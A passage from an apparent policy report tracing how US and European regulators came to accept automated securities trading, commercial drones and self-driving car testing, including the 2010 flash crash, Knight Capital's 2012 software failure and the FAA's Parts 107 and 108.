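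The reason was that automated markets often responded within about a second, and investors did not want to wait for a slower market whose price might be gone by the time it replied. The definition of "immediate" soon became outdated. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) revisited it and noted that the smallest unit of time anyone had suggested in 2005 was 250 milliseconds.

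The SEC was divided over the rule, and two Republican commissioners called it anti-competitive, according to Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC*. The decision was reportedly one reason the New York Stock Exchange bid for the electronic market Archipelago and Nasdaq then decided to buy Instinet. In eighteen years, automated trading had gone from breaking Nasdaq's rules to being required for a price to receive full legal protection.

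### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

By 2010, most traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system were algorithms (MacKenzie 2015). One of the main products there was the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. On May 6, investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. These figures come from a joint report by the staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch published an edited summary of the report as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

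At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It could have used a broker or entered the orders by hand, but it chose an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would try to sell about 9,000 in the next minute instead of 900, even if there were no more genuine buyers than before. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

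High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and hold each position briefly, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44. Volume rose, so the mutual fund's algorithm sold faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the equivalent shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

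In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28, Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard at the exchange, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, selling eased and buyers returned. The price soon began to recover, although the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

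A separate crisis then hit individual shares. Many firms' systems had switched off automatically when prices passed preset limits, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to restart them. Some firms offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market. Sell orders were filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices that dealers post only to meet their duty to quote. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow, which had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, closed down 348.

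News reports widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm that said it had not meant to disrupt the market. The joint report made no specific policy recommendations, which surprised some on Wall Street, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the closest study of high-frequency traders' role. They used exchange records of E-mini trades on May 6 and the three days before. From more than 15,000 accounts, they identified those that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any one time, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts took part in about 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

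Their combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts, a small amount beside a sell order of 75,000. They tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this second-by-second relationship between their holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on ordinary days before it. The slower market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

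So the high-frequency traders neither started the crash nor panicked. But their normal behavior included selling about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, while the price was falling further, and nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying. Regulators had no malfunction to prohibit, because each program had done roughly what its owner intended and the damage came from the programs' combined effect.

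The joint report drew partly on an early version of the study, so the two are not independent evidence. Because Kirilenko and colleagues could see only completed trades, their data do not show whether some firms placed and then cancelled large numbers of orders.

### Price bands and the market access rule

The May 6 crash had not triggered the existing market-wide circuit breakers, so the SEC and the exchanges turned to breakers for individual shares. On June 10, the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule began as a pilot with an expiry date, much as Cortez would later recommend.

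A pause of this kind starts only after a bad trade has happened. Price bands, known as limit up-limit down, replaced the pauses from 2013 and are meant to prevent such trades. Exchanges calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes and refuse trades too far from it, generally more than 5% away for the largest companies. If one of these shares has averaged $40, nobody can buy it above $42 or sell it below $38, so the bands would have blocked a sale at a penny. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

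The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to the brokers through whom orders reach an exchange. A broker must automatically check each order before sending it and reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The rule covers the broker's own orders and those that customers send under the broker's identity. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

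The SEC proposed this rule in January 2010, four months before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. The crash therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, though it may have made adoption easier.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for around 10% of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code the firm had stopped using in 2003.

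The code, called Power Peg, belonged to a router that split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. It used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 engineers prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the software flag that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

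From about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received orders carrying the reused flag, which activated Power Peg. It kept sending small orders because the counter that should have stopped it was no longer there.

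Knight's staff could see a huge position building up in one account but could not tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and these then began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

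Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied, but it did not consider what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on leftover test data, and it fixed only that problem. The duty to have reasonable controls therefore did little while the firm decided what was reasonable.

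Knight lost far more in the market than it paid in SEC penalties, as Thierer could point out, and it merged with a competitor the following year. But the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, and people at other firms traded at those prices too. Knight had humans on the loop throughout, but they had no automatic alarm and no instructions on when to disconnect.

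### European duties and the failure of Regulation AT

The European Union's MiFID II rules, which have applied since January 2018, are more detailed on these points. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before first using it and before any substantial update. It must introduce the algorithm under preset limits, monitor it in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. It also needs a kill switch that immediately cancels all the firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must tell their national regulator that they trade by algorithm, and high-frequency traders need a licence even if they trade only with their own money.

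A kill switch lets staff stop trading before they have found the cause of a problem. Knight's staff made matters worse while they were looking for the cause. A switch would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made, and someone would still have had to decide to use it.

The CFTC tried something similar for American futures. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The rule would have made certain automated trading firms register with the agency and required risk controls at three levels: the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. It would also have let the agency demand a firm's source code without a subpoena. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), firms and trade associations objected to all of these provisions. Many exchanges and trading firms regarded their code as their most valuable secret. The agency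 held a public roundtable and reopened the comment period, and all 19 new letters expressed concern. A revised version in November 2016 reduced the three levels to two, but commenters still found it too prescriptive and too expensive.

In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the plan by three votes to two. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the plan treated automated trading as inherently riskier than other electronic trading and would have fixed in place a list of controls written in 2015. He wrote, "Swimming against the tide of developments like electronic markets is not an option". The agency instead proposed three principles, adopted that December, requiring exchanges to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions and to report serious ones. Commissioner Brian Quintenz supported them because the proposal "merely codifies the existing market practice", which in effect describes ratification. Rostin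 Behnam, who dissented, agreed that exchanges would not have to do anything new, but he saw that as the problem. He pointed out that in late 2019 data traffic in one futures market had reportedly increased tenfold before the exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages.

Regulation AT would not have stopped anyone from trading by machine, so its defeat was not a failed attempt to reverse automation. Nor does the defeat prove that automated trading had become too established to regulate, because the proposal's demand for source code was a weakness of its own. Quintenz thought the demand was probably unconstitutional, and even Dan Berkovitz, who voted against withdrawing the proposal, allowed that parts of the plan may have been "a bridge too far". The commission's membership had also changed since 2015, when it approved the proposal unanimously. Europe introduced licensing, testing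 and kill switches when algorithms were already common in its markets, which suggests that entrenchment didn't make such conditions impossible.

### AI-driven trading and the rules in 2026

The rules written for simpler trading programs largely apply to programs that learn from data. The American market access rule applies to a broker's orders whether a person, a fixed formula or a trained model produced them. In December 2024 CFTC staff reminded firms that existing obligations still applied when they used AI. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets the terms of an order with little or no human involvement, and this definition also covers learning models. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not trading. Britain kept the MiFID rules after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra regulations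 for AI.

An advantage of this approach is that a firm cannot escape a limit by changing its software. It is less suited to a model that keeps learning after its launch. Firms have a duty to test again before a "substantial update", but a model that adjusts itself every night may change a great deal without anyone deciding to update it. The flash crash also showed that programs can do harm together even when each works as intended, and tests of one program at a time are unlikely to reveal this.

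American regulators have meanwhile been revising older rules. On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, the trade-through rule, and a related provision, Newsfile (2026) reported. *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, voted against the rule when he was a commissioner. He now called it "a grave misstep", as quoted in Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*.

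One of the strongest objections came from Citadel Securities, a trading firm that relies on quantitative models. It argued that repeal would move trading away from public exchanges and hurt small investors, while saving only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs, according to CFi.CN's *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026). This objection is another example of how laws, too, gain defenders. The changes could come in early 2027, according to Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026). Repeal would remove the legal preference for automated prices, but it would not take away anyone's permission to trade by machine.

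### Was acceptance deserved?

Firms and trading venues adopted automated trading first, and regulators later accepted it with conditions. The SEC gave electronic markets legal status in 1998 and preferred status in 2005. Most of the limits on what automated systems could do came after 2010, and none of the limits gave the decision on each order back to a person.

No authority has tried to reverse automated trading, so there is no failed reversal to study, but May 6 suggests how difficult it would be. MarketWatch's summary describes firms that went back to manual trading that afternoon and could handle only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. The practice as a whole therefore looks like a fait accompli, much as Collingridge would have predicted. Regulators could still limit it, however, and the SEC introduced its first circuit breakers for single shares in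 five weeks. Regulatory entrepreneurship explains little here, because Peterffy had no crowd of customers to email Nasdaq and the SEC was more accommodating than hostile.

Defenders of automated trading can argue that this history matters little because regulators accepted something that worked, and there is evidence that it did. The Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Trading Systems* (1999) listed lower trading costs among the benefits of the new venues. In 2020 Tarbert cited research that found the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed and transaction costs had fallen. He added that electronic markets had stayed open during the Covid lockdowns while trading floors closed. Regulators could hardly have had such evidence if they had banned automated trading at the start.

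Much of this evidence, though, supports electronic markets in general, where a person can also trade cheaply by clicking a mouse. Less of it supports letting a program make the decisions, although Tarbert did cite one study of algorithmic trading in particular for the claim that it had become easier to find a buyer or seller. Average costs are also a poor measure of the risk of rare failures, which were the main reason for the controls.

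On balance, the reply is persuasive about why automated trading was accepted but weak on why limits came only after crashes. The gains Tarbert described in 2020 had lasted through years of price bands and pre-trade checks, so those limits evidently did not prevent cheap trading. Regulators also did not need a crash to think of them. The Chicago exchange already had its five-second pause on May 6, 2010, and it worked, but the stock markets had no common equivalent for individual shares.

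## Commercial drones: from prohibition to exemptions to general rules, 2007 to 2026

Traders had automated much of their business before the SEC wrote rules for it, but the FAA told companies they could not fly drones in the United States when few had asked to.

The agency did this in a February 2007 policy notice, which barred anyone from flying an unmanned aircraft in American airspace without specific authority. Government bodies could apply for a certificate of authorization. Companies could apply only for an experimental certificate, which covered research, crew training and demonstrations but not paid work. Hobbyists could keep flying under a voluntary advisory circular from 1981, which asked them to keep model aircraft below 400 feet and away from spectators. The notice said businesses could not rely on that circular, so a photography flight that was legal as a hobby became illegal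 if someone paid for the pictures.

The ban had a weak legal basis because the FAA had announced it as policy, without the public-comment procedure that federal agencies must normally follow to make a binding rule.

### The Pirker case

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a foam model aircraft weighing about five pounds around the University of Virginia to film a promotional video. The FAA later fined him $10,000 on a charge of careless or reckless flying, alleging among other things that he had steered the aircraft straight at a person who had to dodge it. The FAA noted in its complaint that he was working for pay, but the charge did not depend on that.

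Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears challenges to FAA penalties. In March 2014, NTSB administrative law judge Patrick Geraghty threw out the fine. He reasoned that the FAA had always treated model aircraft separately from the "aircraft" in its regulations, and that its new reading would also apply the rules to a paper plane. He found that the 2007 notice was not binding. In the terms used earlier, the FAA thought the legal starting position was a prohibition, while the judge thought there was no rule.

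The FAA appealed, which suspended the ruling, and in November 2014 the full board reversed it. The board held that an aircraft is any device used for flight in the air, with or without a pilot aboard, so the ban on reckless flying applied to Pirker's model aircraft. He settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting any wrongdoing.

The case set a narrow formal precedent. It gave the FAA authority over how people fly drones, but it rested on the definition of an aircraft and did not settle whether the 2007 notice had validly banned paid flight. That question mattered less by the time the board ruled, because the FAA had started to grant permission for such flights.

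### Exemptions under Section 333

Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 let the Secretary of Transportation decide that certain drones were safe enough to fly without an airworthiness certificate, which attests to the soundness of an aircraft's design and condition. The FAA called its use of the section an interim bridge to the general rule for small drones that it was already drafting.

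The agency granted the first exemptions in September 2014, to six film and television companies. It wrote a full decision for one of them, Astraeus Aerial, and issued "summary grants" to the other five. Summary grants later became routine for any request that resembled an earlier one. Exemptions thus served as precedents almost from the start, and later applicants could largely copy the safety argument that the first applicant had to develop.

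The FAA also justified the scheme by saying that operators who entered the market legally would gain "a competitive advantage in the UAS marketplace", which would discourage illegal flights. (UAS, for unmanned aircraft system, is the agency's term for a drone and its controls.) So unauthorized flying was common enough to worry the FAA, and it may have sped up the exemptions. But Congress had asked for the policy two years earlier, and no unauthorized operator had grown large enough to force the agency to act, as Uber did with city governments.

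The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 grants. Of the first 25, 20 include photography, video or film among their purposes, and many recipients seem to be very small firms, with names like Drone Monster Aerial Imaging. One planned to film weddings, and another listed about three dozen uses, from inspecting flare stacks to controlling mosquitoes. A few were large companies, such as Raytheon, which wanted to test its radar.

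The first six companies to receive exemptions had to fly only on closed film sets and use pilots with at least a private pilot's licence and a medical certificate. In 2015, the FAA began to accept the cheaper sport and recreational licences, and a driver's licence in place of the medical certificate. The exemptions usually expired after two years.

### What Part 107 kept and what it relaxed

The general rule, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, took effect on August 29, 2016. Businesses that followed it could then fly small drones without an exemption.

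| Term | Typical Section 333 exemption by 2016 | Part 107 as first issued |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 55 pounds | Under 55 pounds |
| Speed | Up to 100 mph | Up to 100 mph |
| Height | 400 feet (200 feet under the standard airspace approval until March 2016) | 400 feet, or higher close to a tall structure |
| Visibility | Pilot must see the drone unaided | The same, though an observer may do the watching if the pilot remains able to |
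| Second person | Observer required | Observer optional |
| Pilot | Licence for crewed aircraft | New drone certificate, earned by a written test |
| Bystanders | 500 feet away, unless sheltered or consenting | No flight directly over them |
| Time of day | Daylight | Daylight, and twilight with lights |
| Other aircraft | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Airworthiness certificate | Not required | Not required |
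| Permission | Exemption for each operator, plus airspace approval | None in uncontrolled airspace |

The limits on the machine carried over with little change. Most of the relaxation concerned who could fly, who had to help and how far away everyone else had to be. A practitioner writing in DRONELIFE remembers the old requirement for a crewed-aircraft licence as one of several "crazy" ones, and it is hard to see how learning to land a plane prepared anyone to fly a camera drone. The new certificate was still meant to make its holders feel like pilots. Rosenkrans (2017), in *High Expectations*, notes that the card was deliberately made to look much like an airline pilot's.

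The exemptions and the final rule in the table probably have similar terms because the same officials wrote both from the same earlier work. The FAA was already drafting the rule when it issued the first exemptions, and it had granted only a few dozen when it published the proposal in February 2015, so it is unlikely to have tried out the rule on exemption holders and then generalized it. The height limit is a possible exception, since the 2015 proposal allowed 500 feet and the final rule lowered this to the 400 feet already in the exemptions. But the FAA also had a safety reason to leave a gap below crewed aircraft, which generally stay above 500 feet, and the 400-foot figure goes back to the hobbyists' circular of 1981.

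### Waivers, night flight and delivery

Part 107 had its own procedure for exceptions. An operator could apply for a waiver of certain rules, including those on night flight, flight over people and keeping the drone in sight, but had to show that the flight would still be safe.

Night flight is the clearest case of a practice first allowed by waiver becoming a general rule. The FAA granted waivers for it more often than for anything else, usually on condition that the drone carry a light visible from three miles and that the crew learn about visual illusions at night. The 2021 amendment let every certified drone pilot fly at night with the same kind of light, without applying for a waiver, and moved the training into the standard test. This was staged expansion in the sense used earlier, though the FAA had not set out in advance how many nights without incident it would need before changing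 the rule.

The same amendment allowed some flights over people, for which waivers had been much rarer. For these flights, the FAA relied more on limits to the injury a falling drone could cause. Waiver experience could therefore lead to a general rule, but was not required for one.

The FAA took longer to allow flight beyond the operator's sight. A pilot who can see the drone can also see a helicopter approaching it. Without that view, the pilot needs another way to detect the helicopter. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond sight by December 2025. Most relied on receiving signals from ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position about once a second. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect aircraft that do not broadcast, and the FAA had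 approved each of them for at least one operator, but aircraft are hard to tell from birds on camera, and microphones pick up wind and traffic.

Delivery companies could not use these waivers, because Part 107 forbids waiving the line-of-sight rule for anyone who carries other people's goods for pay. In effect, they had to become airlines. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, obtained the first air carrier certificate for drone delivery in 2019, under rules written for charter flights and air taxis. Zipline, which had built its business carrying medical supplies in Africa, got its own in 2022. Each also needed exemptions from rules that FAA's *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026) describes as "impossible for unmanned aircraft operators to comply with", such as the requirement to carry certain papers aboard the aircraft. This fits Biber and colleagues'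 definition of policy disruption.

In 2023 the FAA began exempting some companies, including Zipline, from posting observers along the route. The next year it let competitors share the airspace around Dallas, using software that exchanges planned routes and keeps their drones apart. Zipline had made more than a million deliveries on four continents by April 2024, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) records that the agency had certified seven drone carriers by 2025.

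### Part 108 and the disappearing pilot

On August 7, 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight without waivers or exemptions. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and would fly at or below 400 feet in areas the agency had approved for each operator.

Existing rules make the remote pilot the "central actor", according to Zoldi, Hyer and Switzer's chapter on autonomous drones. The FAA's proposal for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would give that role to the company. The FAA reasoned that with growing autonomy "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). According to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would watch the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The coordinator would so be a human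 on the loop. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would decide case by case how many drones a company could fly at once.

Other duties would fall on organizations that today's drone rules barely mention. The manufacturer would declare that its drone meets FAA-accepted industry standards, and would have to keep monitoring the drone and correcting faults after sale. This is similar to how American carmakers certify their own cars, except that the FAA would evaluate the declaration. Separate data companies, also approved by the FAA, could keep drones away from each other and from crewed aircraft. Smaller operations would need a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which involves a closer review. The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) adds that operators would have to report their flight hours and malfunctions, so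 the agency would no longer depend on applicants for its evidence.

If a drone hits something, investigators would ask whether the operator had trained its staff, whether the manufacturer's declaration was true and whether the data service had worked. Often there would be no pilot whose actions they could examine. Spreading responsibility like this suits a system in which nobody steers, but it also lets each organization blame the other two. Naming a supervisor in the application only partly solves that problem.

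Some operators complained that the proposal went too far toward automation. Industry groups told the FAA that having coordinators give high-level commands through software would in practice exclude flying by hand, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The SEC's Rule 611 had put markets that relied on people at a similar disadvantage. Automation has a clear commercial motive, since Commercial UAV News calls the requirement of one pilot for each drone a bottleneck.

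### Which aircraft gives way

Drones under Part 107 must yield to every other aircraft. Part 108 would give them a "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions listed in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). A drone would still yield to any aircraft that is broadcasting its position, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crop duster or glider without a transmitter would have to yield to the drone.

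The FAA received about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed this change. The National Agricultural Aviation Association warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AOPA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, argued that crewed aircraft should always have priority. According to an article on the International Cessna 120-140 Association's website, AOPA pointed out that more than 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system and cannot carry ADS-B. The FAA had considered requiring all aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast their position, but decided against it because of the cost and hoped for a cheap portable transmitter instead.

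The pilots are defending more than old privileges, because a pilot can give way to a drone only if they know it is there. The FAA generally keeps drones from transmitting ADS-B, because large numbers of them could overload the frequency, and the signal they do send, Remote ID, is designed to help police find the operator. According to GAO, an advisory committee recommended a similar change in 2022, and the FAA itself objected that aircraft without transmitters, and police or military aircraft flying with theirs switched off, would have trouble giving way. The 2025 proposal raises the same difficulty.

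Drone companies argue that heavier sensors make a drone more dangerous in a collision, and that few of these sensors would be necessary if every aircraft broadcast its position. The dispute is largely over who should pay for equipment. Some commenters thought the newcomers should pay more, but the proposal would put much of the cost on people who were already flying.

GAO found that the FAA wanted all aircraft to exchange their positions in the future, but had not worked out who would do what, or by when, to get two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. GAO recommended that the FAA work this out, and the Department of Transportation agreed. GAO did not say which aircraft should yield. In January 2026, the FAA reopened comments for 14 days on transmitters and right of way.

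The rule has repeatedly run late. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024 and got one eleven months later. The FAA also missed the February 1, 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final version, DroneXL (2026) reported. The FAA sent its final text to the White House for review on July 10, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). Congress's deadline for the final rule is December 7, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the review was still going on, and nobody outside government knew then whether the right-of-way change had survived.

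### How much the proposal owes to waivers

The exemptions came too late to shape the first draft of Part 107, but the FAA had years of waivers and exemptions to draw on for Part 108, and it does so openly in the proposal. It notes that operators have successfully detected other aircraft with radar, cameras and ADS-B, and it expects "this same level of performance" under the new rule, according to Aerospace America. From the flights around Dallas, the FAA concludes that the industry can largely govern its own traffic system. The legal authority also carries over, since the FAA proposed Part 108 under section 44807, which replaced Section 333 in 2018. That section lets the FAA determine that particular drones are safe and then requires it to set terms for them.

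By the tests set out earlier, this is good evidence that deployment influenced the rule, but the influence is uneven. The drafters probably borrowed the 1,320-pound weight limit from crewed aviation rather than from any drone in service, since American rules long used the same limit for light-sport aeroplanes.

The right-of-way change has the least evidence behind it. Operators built their safety record mostly by listening for aircraft that broadcast their position, whereas the change would give drones priority over aircraft that don't. Operators also generally flew under the old duty to yield. Flights under these waivers, however numerous, can show that drones are good at keeping out of the way, but they provide little evidence of what happens when a crop duster is supposed to yield to a drone.

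The proposal also leaves out some flights that the FAA already allows. *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, Zoldi's summary of an industry meeting, describes a substantial gap between these approved flights and what Part 108 would permit. The FAA would stop issuing new Part 107 waivers for flight beyond sight, and trade groups asked for a "grandfathering" route for operators with a good record because they saw no clear way for them to move to Part 108. If existing flights had left the FAA no choice but to accept them, the proposal would probably have protected them. The final rule may still do so, and that would be better evidence of the operators' influence than anything in the 2025 text.

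### The price of rule by exemption

Critics usually complain that permission came slowly and went to those who could afford to wait. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the trade association AUVSI blames a "patchwork" of waivers and exemptions for limiting growth. Lisa Ellman of the Commercial Drone Alliance told FLYING Magazine, in *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, that operators "feel the consequences of no action every day".

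The complaint that regulators were slow is fair. They granted the first exemptions in the eighth year after the 2007 notice and took nine years to issue a general rule for flying a camera drone within sight of its owner. The delay did harm that no accident report will show, such as leaving people to inspect roofs from ladders.

The charge of favoritism fits delivery better than photography. Thousands of small photographers got Section 333 exemptions, largely because the FAA let them reuse the case that the first film companies had made. A safety case for delivery flights without observers depends on a company's own aircraft and software, which a competitor cannot copy, and the applicant must also satisfy the rules for an air carrier. The FAA issued only seven certificates in about six years. Gunn (2026), in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*, reported in August that Amazon,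 one of the seven holders, was expanding drone delivery to nearly 500 cities. Part 108 was still unpublished at the time. The lack of a general rule evidently did not hold back a company of Amazon's size, but it may have held back its rivals.

In return, the public got control. Each exemption named an operator, set conditions and usually expired, so the FAA could decline to renew it without taking a right away from a whole industry. Pollman and Barry would have expected it to be hard to act faster than a national regulator could respond, and Pirker, the most prominent person to test the FAA, gained only eight months of uncertainty. However, that control weakens as the exempted networks grow, because refusing to renew Amazon's exemption would affect customers in hundreds of cities, far more people than refusing a film crew's.

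The FAA's newest remedy for delay reduces public input. Exemptions normally require public notice and a showing that the flight benefits the public, and the FAA advises applicants to allow at least 120 days. Section 927 of a 2024 law lets the agency grant waivers without either step, though it promises the same safety analysis. In April 2026 it announced that suitable cases include new kinds of operation, "often without precedent", where public comment might be premature. Under the older exemption rules, the chance that an exemption will set a precedent is a reason to seek public comment first. The FAA will also consider whether other airspace users would have to change their routines, but an applicant can qualify on novelty alone.

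## Self-driving cars reach public roads, 2009 to 2018

Google began testing self-driving cars on California's roads in 2009 without needing anyone's permission. Two years earlier, the FAA had barred companies from flying drones for pay.

Early that year the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged their engineers to have a car complete ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). Google (2010) made the project public in October 2010, announcing that its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles, including across the Golden Gate Bridge, along the Pacific Coast Highway and all the way around Lake Tahoe. Part of Lake Tahoe's shore is in Nevada, so the cars had probably driven in that state before it had a law about them. A trained person always sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, according to The Next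 Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010). In the terms used earlier, this was a first deployment with a human on the loop.

California had many rules about how to operate a vehicle, but the law did not "require that a person drive a vehicle", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2012). The drafters of those rules presumably assumed there would be a human driver. Biber and colleagues would expect problems when a rule presumes a human operator, but because California law never stated that assumption as a requirement, it allowed machines to drive.

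### The first statutes

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars, Assembly Bill 511, in June 2011. It required the state to write rules on safety standards, insurance and testing sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada authorizes driverless cars (like the ones at Google)* (2011).

In *Google looking to make driverless cars legal in Nevada*, Yirka (2011) reported that May that Google had hired a lobbyist, David Goldwater, to press for legalization. According to Motor Authority, the company also wanted an exception to the distracted-driving laws so that people in the driver's seat could text. The Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry* says Nevada acted "at the behest of Google". Goldwater told the newspaper that Google had come to Nevada after regulatory issues in California, but he did not specify them.

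It is less certain that the idea for the bill came from Google. A Stanford CIS (2011) commentary, published in April before the news about Goldwater, guessed that a newspaper article about Google's tests had prompted the bill, because the article was among the legislature's exhibits. Either way, the tests in California helped to bring about the law in Nevada. Lake Tahoe News (2012) reported that Nevada's motor vehicle department wrote the regulations with Google, carmakers, insurers, universities and police. The governor rode in one of Google's cars in July 2011, too late to affect the statute but before the regulations were written.

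Nevada's program required applicants to describe their technology, pass a road test with state officials and have already driven at least 10,000 miles. Permits lasted a year and could exclude driving on highways or in fog. The mileage rule favored companies that had begun testing before there was a law, but the minimum was so far below Google's total that the rule was probably not written to fit Google.

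California followed with SB 1298 in 2012. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis names the bill's author, State Senator Alex Padilla, as its source and lists Google only as one of five supporters. But the Los Angeles Times' *Plan for self-driving cars passes California Senate hurdle* reported that several lawmakers had tried Google's self-driving Prius and "came away convinced". A press release for the bill, which California Newswire published, mentioned that Google's cars had safely covered more than 200,000 miles in the state. By the tests set out earlier, this is good evidence that the deployment influenced the law, although the mileage figure came from Google and the release gave no figure to compare it with.

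SB 1298 set different conditions for three uses:

- For testing, a licensed driver chosen by the manufacturer had to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. The company needed $5 million in insurance or an equivalent.
- For use beyond testing, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to approve an application. The manufacturer had to certify, among other things, that the car would alert its operator to a failure and save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a crash.
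- For cars with nobody inside, the DMV could add further requirements. It had to hold public hearings on the rules and tell the legislature about each application, and no approval could take effect for 180 days.

The bill would leave anyone's existing authority to operate self-driving cars unchanged until 120 days after the DMV adopted its regulations, so Google could continue testing. It also excluded driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control, that could not drive a car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Uber would later base its case on that exclusion.

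### Permits in California, an executive order in Arizona

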